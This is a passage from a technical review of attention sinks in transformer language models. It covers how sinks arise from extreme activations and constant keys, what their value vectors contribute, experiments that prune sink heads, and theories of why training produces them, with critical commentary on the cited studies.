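The mask lets full stops and line breaks attend to the tokens before them. But according to Sun and colleagues, their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned scale factors of the early normalization steps, so they have unusually large values after normalization. Many early heads then give most of such a token's attention to the token itself, whatever precedes it. Its attention output is therefore close to that of a first token, and the same feed-forward block amplifies it.

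This account doesn't explain why, in Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break develops massive activations but later ones don't. A full stop has the same embedding wherever it appears, so by this argument later full stops should attend to themselves just as strongly as the first.

Some tokens become sinks much deeper in the network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* attributes these later sinks to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, which map certain tokens onto the direction of the existing sink. The longer the resulting vector, the stronger the new sink and the more layers it lasts. Normalization removes length, so a longer vector probably has this effect because it outweighs more of the token's other content.

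### From extreme values to a constant key

Normalization shrinks the extreme values before they reach an attention block. Suppose one of 4,096 channels has the value 2,000 and all the others are 1 or −1. Normalization rescales the vector to length 64, so the extreme channel becomes 63.97 and the others shrink to about 0.03, a thirtieth of their size in an ordinary token. The token is now nearly identical to any other token with the same extreme channel. Doubling the extreme value to 4,000 would only raise the normalized value to 63.99, so above a certain size the exact value hardly matters.

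The scale factors change the numbers in a real model, but the pattern is the same. Li and colleagues measured the first token's normalized vector in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B (counting layers from 0). Channel 2533 was about 260 times as large as the average channel.

A head computes the key from this normalized vector $\tilde h$. If only the channels in a small set $C$ matter, the key is approximately

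$$k \approx \sum_{c \in C} \tilde h_c\, w_c$$

where $w_c$ is row $c$ of the head's key matrix. The rows are fixed after training and the values $\tilde h_c$ are nearly constant, so the key is nearly the same for every text. Sun and colleagues report that the keys of sink tokens usually vary in only one or two dimensions, although a key in these models has 128.

If every input starts with the same marker, the first key is the same for every input, so models without a marker are a better test. Shi and colleagues gave one such model, Qwen3-4B, inputs from several tasks and found that, from layer 7 on, the first token's vector had almost the same direction in all of them.

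### Why a short key can get most of the weight

The first token has by far the longest vector in the residual stream, so one might expect it to have a long key as well. Gu and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3-8B: the first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens. The score depends on length and angle together:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i \rVert\, \lVert k_j \rVert \cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}$$

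Here $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in a query or key, and the double bars stand for geometric length. For example, suppose a head has 128 dimensions and a query of length 15. If the first token's key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8 to the query, and the other keys have length 15 and a cosine of 0.05, then the first token's logit is 5.3 and each of the others is 1.0. This gap of 4.3 gives the first token about 74 times as much weight as any other token, although its key is only a third as long.

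These figures are invented, but Gu and colleagues found the same combination in Llama-3-8B, where the first token had a comparatively small product of lengths and a large cosine. They measured both after Llama had rotated the queries and keys according to their positions. The derivation of the constant key leaves out this rotation, which could have made the cosine small.

All heads in a layer receive the same normalized vector, so whether a head becomes a sink head depends on its own query and key matrices. Sun and colleagues propose that the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink key than to ordinary keys in a sink head, and closer to ordinary keys in other heads. They illustrate this with a t-SNE plot of two heads.

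For each head in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues compared the sink key with the main direction of the query matrix, the one along which the matrix can produce the longest queries. In the heads where the two were closely aligned, almost 100% of tokens had a positive score with the sink key. This fits the proposal but doesn't settle it, because a positive score yields a sink only if the other keys score clearly lower. Alignment alone also doesn't explain why the scores are positive, since queries along the main direction could just as well point the opposite way. The queries of a sink head must therefore share some component that fixes the sign for every input.

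### The GPT-2 circuit

In GPT-2, an explicit parameter supplies much of that common component. GPT-2 adds a learned bias vector $b_Q$ to every query, and it also adds a learned vector $p_i$ to the embedding of whatever token stands at position $i$. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, multiplied out the attention score and isolated the part

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

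where $x_j$ is the input vector of token $j$ and $W_K$ the key matrix. This part doesn't depend on the query token. If $\Delta_j$ is large, token $j$ gets a higher score from every position in the text. In most heads of the deeper layers, it is far larger for the first token than for any other.

The first position vector, $p_1$, causes the sink. The feed-forward block of the first layer turns $p_1$ into a vector with extreme values in three coordinates (138, 378 and 447), each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In almost all layers, $b_Q$ and $W_K$ together give the most weight to these same coordinates.

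Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this circuit by disabling or swapping components in GPT-2 small. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each (ordinary language, mathematics and code) and measured the attention from the second half of each text to the first position.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero, keep $p_1$ | 0.561 |
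| Replace $p_1$ with $p_2$ | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| After the first feed-forward block, swap the directions of the raw vectors $p_1$ and $p_2$ | 0.557 |
| At the same place, swap the directions of the processed position vectors | 0.035 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 |
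| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

If attention were spread evenly, the value would be about 0.034. Replacing $p_1$ or swapping the processed vectors therefore removes the sink at the first position completely, while which token comes first makes no difference. The evidence for the query bias is weaker, because without the bias the first position still gets more than seven times its even share. Something else must also favour that position, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified these secondary contributors.

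Another intervention changed coordinate 447, the largest of the three, which reaches about 3,000 at the first token. Scaling it up slightly, just after normalization, raised attention to the first token in 99.9% of heads and positions from layer 4 to layer 11 (the last layer, counting from 0). Scaling it down had the opposite effect. The test used one short prompt, and the 99.9% describes only the direction of the change, not its size. Still, the result fits the proposed mechanism well, because almost all queries in these layers have a positive product with the key weights for coordinate 447.

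The full key can behave differently from this one coordinate. In one head of layer 7, the first token's key, with its bias included, has a negative score with most queries. The first token still gets the most attention there because the other keys have even lower scores, since they are longer and point further away from the queries.

### Where the GPT-2 and Llama routes differ

In both families, the first token acquires a few extreme values early on, and many heads then produce queries that align with the resulting key. Different parts of the network cause this in each family.

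In GPT-2, the process starts from a learned vector for the first position. Llama models have no position vectors, so the process has to start from the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. This is why repeating one token throughout a text removes the first-position sink in Llama models but not in GPT2-XL.

Amplification also works differently in GPT-2. Its feed-forward blocks have no gate to multiply two projections, so the quadratic formula does not apply. Most of the growth in coordinate 447 comes from the block in layer 2 (counting from 0), so the first-layer block that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied probably only starts this growth. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model that normalizes block outputs as well as inputs, the extreme value builds up gradually across all layers.

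Llama models have no query bias that could align all queries with the sink key. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a feature with the same value in every token's vector could do this instead, but they did not test this. They also point out that sinks occur in models without query biases, in models without feed-forward blocks and in models without position encodings. No single circuit can therefore explain all sinks, and disabling a component removes the sink only in models that rely on that component.

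### Hidden states before the sink forms

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (October 2026) describes the layers just before a sink appears. For each prompt, its method stacks the vectors of all tokens after a given layer into a matrix, subtracts the average vector from each, and computes the singular values. These measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A few summary statistics then describe whether the variation is spread over many directions or concentrated in a few.

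Sinks tend to form at a typical depth in each model, so almost anything that changes with depth would seem to predict them. The paper therefore compares only prompts in the same model and at the same layer, some of which will form a sink sooner than others. A classifier that used only the current attention predicted whether the sink would form in the next layer with an average precision of 0.857, where 1 is perfect. Adding the singular-value statistics raised this to 0.913. In a stricter comparison, the statistics helped predict sinks that would form within the next two or three layers, but not within four. The size of the effect is uncertain. On 372 new Qwen3 prompts, the improvement in predicting a sink exactly two layers ahead was no longer clearly different from zero.

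The singular values seem to reflect a wider change in the hidden states than the extreme activation alone. One huge vector would dominate the whole matrix, so the paper also gave the classifier simple measures of the largest activations. The singular values still improved the prediction, but they added almost nothing once the classifier had a broader set of 18 activation measures.

The paper also reports an experiment that changed the singular values directly, after a layer had computed its attention, and measured the sinks in later layers. These changes had a larger effect than random changes of the same size. Changes in the direction learned from the data weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The effects were small, with sink strength differing by about 0.01 to 0.06 between changes in that direction and changes in the opposite one. In Qwen2.5, the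 next layer's queries also matched the first token's key less well, which ties the result to the alignment mechanism.

The timing of sinks in Qwen3 is harder to fit into Sun and colleagues' account. In 40 of 50 prompts, a sink formed at layer 7, directly after the extreme activation appeared at layer 6. In the other ten, the sink formed at layer 3, three layers before the extreme activation. The paper counted only activations above a threshold, which it varied from 2,000 to 20,000, so smaller outliers may have been present earlier, but the extreme activations cannot have caused those ten sinks.

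## What do sink tokens contribute through their value vectors?

Each token adds its value vector, multiplied by its attention weight, to a head's output, so a token with a very short value vector can get most of the weight and still add little. In the ten-token example, the sink had 94.3% of the weight and each of the other nine tokens had 0.64%. If those nine have mutually perpendicular value vectors of length 1, their weighted sum has length 0.019. The length of the sink's contribution is 0.943 times the length of its value vector.

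| Length of the sink's value vector | Sink's part of the output | Other nine tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.943 | 0.019 |
| 0.30 | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

In the last row, the nine tokens supply almost the whole output with less than 6% of the weight. When the sink's value vector has a length of 0.05, the sink's part of the output is still more than twice as long as theirs. In a strong sink head, the sink's value vector has to be extremely short for its part to be a negligible share of the output, and a moderately short one mainly makes the whole output small.

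If the sink's value vector is exactly zero, the output is an ordinary attention average over the other tokens, scaled down. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* writes this as

$$o_i = (1-\alpha_{i,\mathrm{sink}})\sum_{j \ne \mathrm{sink}} \tilde\alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where the weights $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ are those of the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The sink weight then works like a volume control. At 94.3%, it turns the head down to 5.7% of the output it would otherwise produce.

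### How short the value vectors are

For each attention head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, divided the length of the first token's value vector by the median length of the others. The typical ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the model. The paper describes this as 3 to 10 times smaller, but these ratios correspond to about 3 to 20 times smaller.

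These value vectors are short but not zero, and the table above shows that this matters when the attention weight is large. Mudarisov and colleagues also checked which token has the largest product of weight and value length for each query, and classified each head by the token that most often ranked first. That token was the sink in 20% to 24% of heads in Llama-2-7B, 41% in Mistral-7B and about 60% in Llama-3.2-1B. In those heads, the sink usually contributes more to the output than any other single token, despite its short value vector.

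*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls sinks "computationally active" only if they have sizeable value vectors, since only those sinks can dominate the output at many positions.

### Which way they point

Length leaves out direction. Two vectors that point the same way reinforce each other, and two that point opposite ways cancel. *Contribution Weights* therefore measures how far a token's part of the output points in the direction of the whole output:

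$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, and $o_i$ is the head's output. Most of the results instead use the combined output of all heads in the layer as $o_i$. The contributions sum to 1, and a token that opposes the output has a negative contribution.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token gets 70.8% of the attention on average but makes only 14.2% of the contribution. (The paper prints the same figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.) The attention weight on the first token explains only 8% of the variance in its contribution, compared with 45% for later tokens. The length and direction of the first token's value vector together explain 73%.

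The value vectors of sink tokens tend to point slightly away from those of other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the two groups is about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors have a similarity of about +0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues also found negative similarity between sink and other tokens' values in all five of their models, with typical values from −0.1 to −0.2.

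*Contribution Weights* interprets this as a correction. A query gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens. Because their value vectors share a direction, their small contributions add up to a drift along it, and the sink's opposing value vector cancels the drift.

The sizes needed for this cancellation are at least plausible. If the nine ordinary values in the example have a cosine of 0.2 with one another, their combined part of the output grows from 0.019 to 0.031. If the sink's value has length 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them, its part of the output has length 0.094. This has a component of 0.035 that points directly against their combined part and slightly more than cancels it, and a perpendicular component of 0.087. The total output has length 0.088, nearly three times what it would be with a sink value of zero. The term "suppression" therefore leaves out the larger component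 that the sink adds in another direction.

The paper gives further evidence from the length of the head output, which it approximates by

$$\lVert o_i \rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 \lVert \tilde v_1 \rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $\kappa$ is the length of the other tokens' average value, and $\gamma$ is the dot product of that average with the sink's value. If the sink merely switched the head off, the output should be shortest when the sink gets all the weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the minimum comes earlier. In the example above it comes at a weight of 0.91.

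That is weaker evidence for cancellation than it looks, because a sink value perpendicular to the others would also put the minimum below 1, at 0.97. When the paper sets the sink's value to zero, the short head outputs all move into the cone of directions that contains most ordinary values. This result has a similar weakness. The move is almost inevitable, because without the sink each output is a sum of ordinary values with positive weights.

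### Setting the sink's value to zero

The better test is whether predictions get worse when the value vector is reduced. *Contribution Weights* scaled the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, on 128 educational web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, which shouldn't happen if the vector had no effect. But scaling shrinks both the cancelling part and the perpendicular part, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the cancelling part. Removing only the component along the other tokens' shared direction would separate the two.

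*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* computed the cached keys and values as usual, then set the first token's value vector to zero, either in every head or only in heads that give that token more than 75% of their attention weight on average. The scores below are percentages. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and the average covers nine benchmarks.

| Model | Value set to zero in | MMLU | Average |
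|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no head | 75.42 | 70.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | every head | 50.27 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | strong sink heads only | 75.46 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | no head | 79.05 | 66.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | every head | 74.67 | 65.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | strong sink heads only | 79.05 | 67.09 |

The paper calls the loss from zeroing the first token's value in every head "negligible", which is hard to reconcile with a 25-point drop on MMLU. Its result for the strong sink heads is more convincing. Zeroing the value in those heads made no measurable difference to the average scores, so the damage must come mostly from heads that give the first token a moderate share of attention. Those heads may have longer value vectors for the first token, or may use it for something else. If cancelling drift were essential in the strong sink heads, zeroing the value there should have lowered the scores, at least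 in these two models.

The effect of zeroing a sink's value also depends on how the experiment does it. In a separate test, *Contribution Weights* ranked tokens by attention weight and zeroed the values of the top ones layer by layer, starting from the lowest layer. When the ranking included sinks, the models collapsed immediately. The first token attends only to itself, so zeroing its value also removes its own attention output, including in the early layers where its extreme activations form. This probably destroys the sink. Zeroing the cached value after the first token has been processed leaves that token's own vector unchanged.

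### Influence without information

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026), a study of models that take video, audio and text together, makes the strongest claims about what sink values contribute. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Yoo and colleagues found that the sink's keys and values have small norms but are not uniformly small across their coordinates. Since most tokens attend strongly to the sink, its value adds a shared term, which they call a bias, to nearly all their outputs.

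To test whether this direction is useful, they rotated the head outputs of other tokens towards it, keeping the lengths unchanged. Accuracy rose on all three parts of AVHBench, a benchmark that tests whether models imagine sounds or objects that aren't there. The gains were small (80.11% to 80.81%, 75.41% to 75.72%, and 59.87% to 60.50%), but they suggest that the sink's direction isn't just noise.

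Two of the paper's other experiments are weaker evidence about values than it suggests. One set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero. Attention to the sink largely vanished, and accuracy on AVUT, a video benchmark, fell from 65.79% to 61.31%. But this change also moves attention onto other tokens, which would lower accuracy even if the sink's value were zero. The other experiment removed single heads. Removing a head with a sink weight of 0.76 improved the results on two parts of AVHBench by a combined 1.36%, while removing one with a sink weight of 0.78 worsened them by 3.91%. But a head with a sink weight of 0.78 still gives 22% of its attention to other tokens, and removing the head also removes their contribution.

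Under the causal mask, a start marker's key and value in a given head are the same for every text. The value can shift every output in a useful direction, but it carries no information about the text. Only the amount of it that a head adds can vary, because the attention weight depends on the query.

Yoo and colleagues changed this by letting the sink attend to later tokens. The sink's head outputs stayed almost identical, and accuracy rose only slightly, for example from 70.91% to 71.08% on AVHBench. These results are more consistent with the sink adding a fixed, shared bias than with it storing content.

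Unlike a sink at the first token, a sink later in a text can attend to the tokens before it. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that such sinks "catch" the attention of a group of tokens and "tag" the group with a common value. In one head with two sinks, the outputs formed separate groups according to which sink each token attended to. Two sinks with different values would produce such groups in any case. The result shows that the head writes a label, but not whether later layers use it.

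Vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, contain both kinds of sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish a "NOP" sink, whose near-zero value leaves the other tokens unchanged, from a "broadcast" sink, whose ordinary-sized value reaches all of them. For the first kind they prove a bound. If a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight and the head output is no longer than $\delta$, then

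$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With the 94.3% sink, a longest value of 1 and an output of at most 0.1, the sink's value can be at most 0.17 long. In DINOv2-G, a large vision model, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks with values less than a fifth of the usual length, mostly in early and middle layers, and another with ordinary lengths in deeper layers. A picture of the attention weights would look the same for both.

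### Removing sink heads

If a head's output is negligible, the model should work without the head. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored each head in six ways, including by its average attention weight on the first token, the entropy of its attention, and the lengths of its value vectors and output. They got six more scores by dividing each of these six by its layer average. On every pass through the model, they zeroed the outputs of heads whose score was beyond a chosen threshold, and they measured the model's accuracy on MMLU.

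When heads were ranked by first-token weight, an average of 4.61% could be switched off while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the other scores for each model, the average was 12.18%. This comparison somewhat favours the second figure, because it uses the best of eleven scores, chosen after seeing the results. However, one score, the length of the head output relative to its layer, did well almost everywhere. It was the best score in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13.

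The gap was widest in the OLMo-2 models. In the instruction-tuned one, first-token weight identified 1.46% of heads as removable, while output length identified 19.54%. A possible reason is that few of this model's heads are strong sink heads. To select 15% of its heads on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the cutoff for first-token weight at 0.077, so most of the heads selected there can't have been strong sink heads. The poor result shows that heads can be inactive without a first-token sink, but it is weak evidence about whether strong sink heads are active.

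Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) permanently removed sink heads in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They ranked heads by their average weight on the start marker over MMLU questions, then zeroed the highest-ranked heads' parts of the output matrix. They spared the first and last layers and did not retrain or rescale anything. The table gives the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

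| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 | 10.21 | 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 | 17.31 | 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 | 0.694 | 10.18 | 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 | 7.71 | 20.55 |

This is a good result on multiple-choice questions. Wanda-SP, a pruning method that uses weights and activations, left Llama-3.1-8B with an accuracy of 0.572 at the same ratio, but with a much better perplexity of 10.75.

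Pruning did more harm on tasks that require longer answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a pruning ratio of 12.5% lowered Gemma-3-12B's score from 0.715 to 0.667 and Qwen3-4B's from 0.861 to 0.317. The Qwen3 result means that some of the sink heads Sok and colleagues removed, which they call "dumping grounds" for surplus attention, help the model solve problems of this kind, even if they appear to contribute little on exam questions.

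Mudarisov and colleagues found a similarly loose relation when they removed heads one at a time from Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. Heads with more attention weight on the sink tended to matter less, but the rank correlations were only between −0.13 and −0.50. Sink weight is therefore a reasonable way to choose which heads to test for removal, but it doesn't predict their importance well enough to replace those tests.

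### Why removing the token does more damage

Many sink heads can be removed with little effect, yet removing the sink token can ruin a model's performance. The ten-token example shows how both can be true. As at the start, the sink's value vector has length 0.05, and the other nine are perpendicular vectors of length 1.

| Intervention | Sink's part of the output | Other nine tokens together |
|---|---|---|
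| None | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0 | 0.019 |
| Remove the head | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the sink token | 0 | 0.333 |

The first two interventions subtract a small vector. Removing the token shifts its attention weight to the other nine tokens, which makes their contribution 17.5 times as large. This happens in every sink head at once, whereas pruning affects only the chosen heads and leaves the sink in place in the others.

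Fesser and colleagues confirmed the difference directly in pretrained vision transformers. For sinks with near-zero values, zeroing the value barely changed the final representations of the image patches, but blocking attention to the sinks or giving them an ordinary value vector disrupted those representations. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value was harmful. Replacing it with another sink's value did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary token's, so even these sinks seem to have largely interchangeable values.

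## Why does training produce sinks at all?

The training objective rewards only accurate next-token prediction, so sinks must either improve those predictions or accompany something that does. Sinks also form late. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* counts the heads that favour the first token at least 30 times as strongly as other tokens. Pythia 1B had none at step 512 of 143,000 and 14 out of 128 at step 3,000. In OLMo 1B, the share of such heads rose from 7% to 70% between 117 billion and 264 billion training tokens, after induction heads had formed by 23 billion.

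Su and colleagues sort the proposed explanations into those that derive sinks from the mathematics of attention and those that describe how sinks build up during training. Explanations of both kinds can apply to the same head.

### Heads with nothing to add

The oldest explanation is the "no-op" that Clark and colleagues suggested for BERT, in which a head with nothing useful to add must still put its attention weight somewhere. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) extended this to explain the extreme activations. A head can add very little by attending to a token with a short value vector, but only if it keeps its weight off all the other tokens. That takes a large logit gap, and an earlier feed-forward block has to produce a huge value for the gap to stay large after normalization. Because the softmax never outputs exactly zero, training keeps pushing the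 gap wider.

In a fine-tuned BERT, over 97% of the extreme values in layers 10 and 11 were at separators, full stops and commas. The coordinate with the most extreme values belonged to a head that put nearly all its attention weight on these tokens, and their value vectors were short.

Bondarenko and colleagues also trained BERT with a softmax that can output exact zeros, because it stretches the weights slightly and then clips them:

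$$\alpha' = \mathrm{clip}\big((1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$, the largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. With $\gamma = -0.003$, the largest activation was still 688, although exact zeros were possible there too. The length of the texts may explain the difference. Spreading attention evenly over 128 tokens, the maximum in this experiment, gives each token a weight of 0.008. The stronger setting turns every weight below 0.029 into zero, so a head can output nothing by spreading its attention evenly. The weaker setting only removes weights below 0.003, so the head still needs a sink. The extreme values disappeared when heads could output nothing without a sink, which supports the no-op account more than the argument about exact zeros.

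### Active and dormant heads

Pruning experiments show that some sink heads matter for certain tasks. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) propose in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that such heads are active on some inputs and dormant on others. In Llama-2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but has varied attention patterns on computer code. Setting its output to zero made predictions much worse on code and hardly changed them on Wikipedia.

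To study how training produces sinks, Guo and colleagues built a small task with 64 characters. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with frequencies taken from Shakespeare. But "t", "e" and the space are triggers, and the character after a trigger repeats the one before it. In a model with one head and one feed-forward block, the feed-forward block learned the frequencies and the head learned the copying. At all other characters, where no copying was needed, the head attended to the start marker.

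In a simplified version of this model, the prediction scores after an ordinary character $v$ are

$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \sum_k \frac{M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,e_k$$

Here $p_v$ holds the correct frequencies, $\alpha$ is the start marker's logit, and $\beta$ is its value vector. All other logits are 0. The text contains $M$ other tokens, of which $M_k$ are character $k$. Each token of character $k$ adds $\xi_k$ to that character's score.

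The first term is already the right answer, and the last is noise. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the noise but gives $\beta$ more influence. Training then pushes $\beta$ towards a vector with equal entries, which raises all scores by the same amount and so changes no prediction. From a random start, this makes $\beta$ about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ times shorter. Once the entries of $\beta$ are nearly equal, $\alpha$ can safely rise further, and a higher $\alpha$ makes any remaining differences between them add more to the loss. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

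They prove that, with a harmless $\beta$, $\alpha$ grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$ with training time $t$. The sink therefore keeps growing, and the weight left on ordinary tokens is roughly $M/\sqrt{t}$, so halving that weight takes four times as much training.

By the same theorem, the error is also minimal when $\alpha$ is small, provided that $\beta$ exactly cancels the noise, so the theory doesn't require a strong sink. But this cancellation relies on the simplifying assumption that the character counts $M_k$ never change. In real texts they vary, and a fixed value vector cannot cancel varying noise. That may be why the trained models ended up with a large $\alpha$.

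Sinks develop similarly in large models. In layer 24 of OLMo-7B, attention to the first token and the full stop quickly rose above 90%. The value vectors of these tokens became shorter between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the logit gap kept growing roughly logarithmically. These measurements come from a single short test text. Much of the rise in attention seems to have come before the value vectors shortened, whereas *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* proposes that short values come first and the sink follows.

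*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that some early induction heads later became sink heads, and that the model then no longer depended on them to continue repeated sequences. This fits the idea that a head with no useful function becomes a sink head. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes sinks more generally as a way to rescale the contributions of other tokens, with a dormant head as the extreme case.

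### A task that forces a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for one task and one kind of model, no arrangement of weights can silence a head without a sink. In the task, each text begins with a start marker that has no content, and the tokens after it carry random numbers. One of these tokens, at a random position, is the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of all the tokens from position 2 through the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero.

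The main theorem covers models with a single softmax head. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, if the model's worst-case error is small enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{at every position } i \text{ except the trigger.}$$

The first three positions show why. Position 1 can attend only to itself and must output zero, so the start marker's value vector must be almost zero. If position 2 is not the trigger, its output is essentially $\alpha_{22}$ times the value vector of token 2, and this must also be almost zero. So either $\alpha_{22}$ or the value vector must be tiny. The value vector can't be, because when position 3 is the trigger, the output there has to include half of token 2. So $\alpha_{22}$ must be tiny, which puts nearly all of position 2's weight on the start marker. The full proof extends this argument to later positions.

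ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to 1, solves the task exactly with no weight on the start marker. Small trained models behaved as predicted: softmax attention put nearly all its weight on the start marker at every position except the trigger, while ReLU attention put almost none on it.

For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that some layer has a sink at some position. The models in the proofs also have one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks, and the result fails when a layer has two heads. One head can always output the mean of the tokens after the start marker, while a second head outputs the negative of that mean. Away from the trigger, the two outputs cancel exactly and neither head attends to the start marker. At the trigger, the second head attends to the start marker instead and outputs zero, which leaves the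 correct mean.

The multi-head models that Ran-Milo trained still formed sinks, including in all four heads of a two-layer model. So training evidently finds sinks easily, even where the theorem doesn't show they are necessary.

Some heads in real models do something similar to this task. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

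### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks limit what they call over-mixing across the network. Attention adds averages of other tokens to each token, and after many layers this can make all the tokens nearly alike.

A toy model shows how much a sink can do. Two ordinary tokens have the vectors $a$ and $b$. Each gives a share $\sigma$ of its attention to a sink with a zero value vector and splits the rest evenly between $a$ and $b$:

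$$a' = a + \tfrac{1-\sigma}{2}(a+b), \qquad b' = b + \tfrac{1-\sigma}{2}(a+b)$$

The difference $a-b$ never changes, but the sum $a+b$ grows by a factor of $2-\sigma$ in every layer. Without a sink, the difference therefore shrinks relative to the sum by a factor of $2^{32}$, or about 4 billion, over 32 layers. With 90% of the attention on the sink ($\sigma = 0.9$), the factor is only $1.1^{32}$, or about 21. Keeping the factor at 21 over 126 layers would take a sink with 97.5% of the attention, so deeper models should have stronger sinks.

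For real transformers, Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much a small change to token $i$ in the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

A path is a chain of tokens along which the change can travel, one step per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of all heads' attention weights for one step, plus a term for the residual stream, and $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. The causal mask stops the first token from receiving anything from later tokens, so no path from a later token runs through it. Attention to the first token therefore leaves less for all these paths, which would explain why sinks favour that position. The bound leaves out how the change alters the attention weights,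 so the actual effect may not follow it closely.

The Llama 3.1 family fits the prediction about depth. These sink ratios use a strict threshold of 0.8.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink ratio | Heads below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46.0% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.5% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.3% | about 3,500 |

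But deeper models also have more heads. A model with sixteen times as many heads may have more that aren't needed on a given text, which would also be consistent with the no-op account. In small models trained from scratch, sinks were more common after training on longer contexts and almost absent when the context was 128 tokens.

A more direct test changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the prompt had no start marker. But removing the marker may simply break the model. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from the input of a small model that had always been trained with it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

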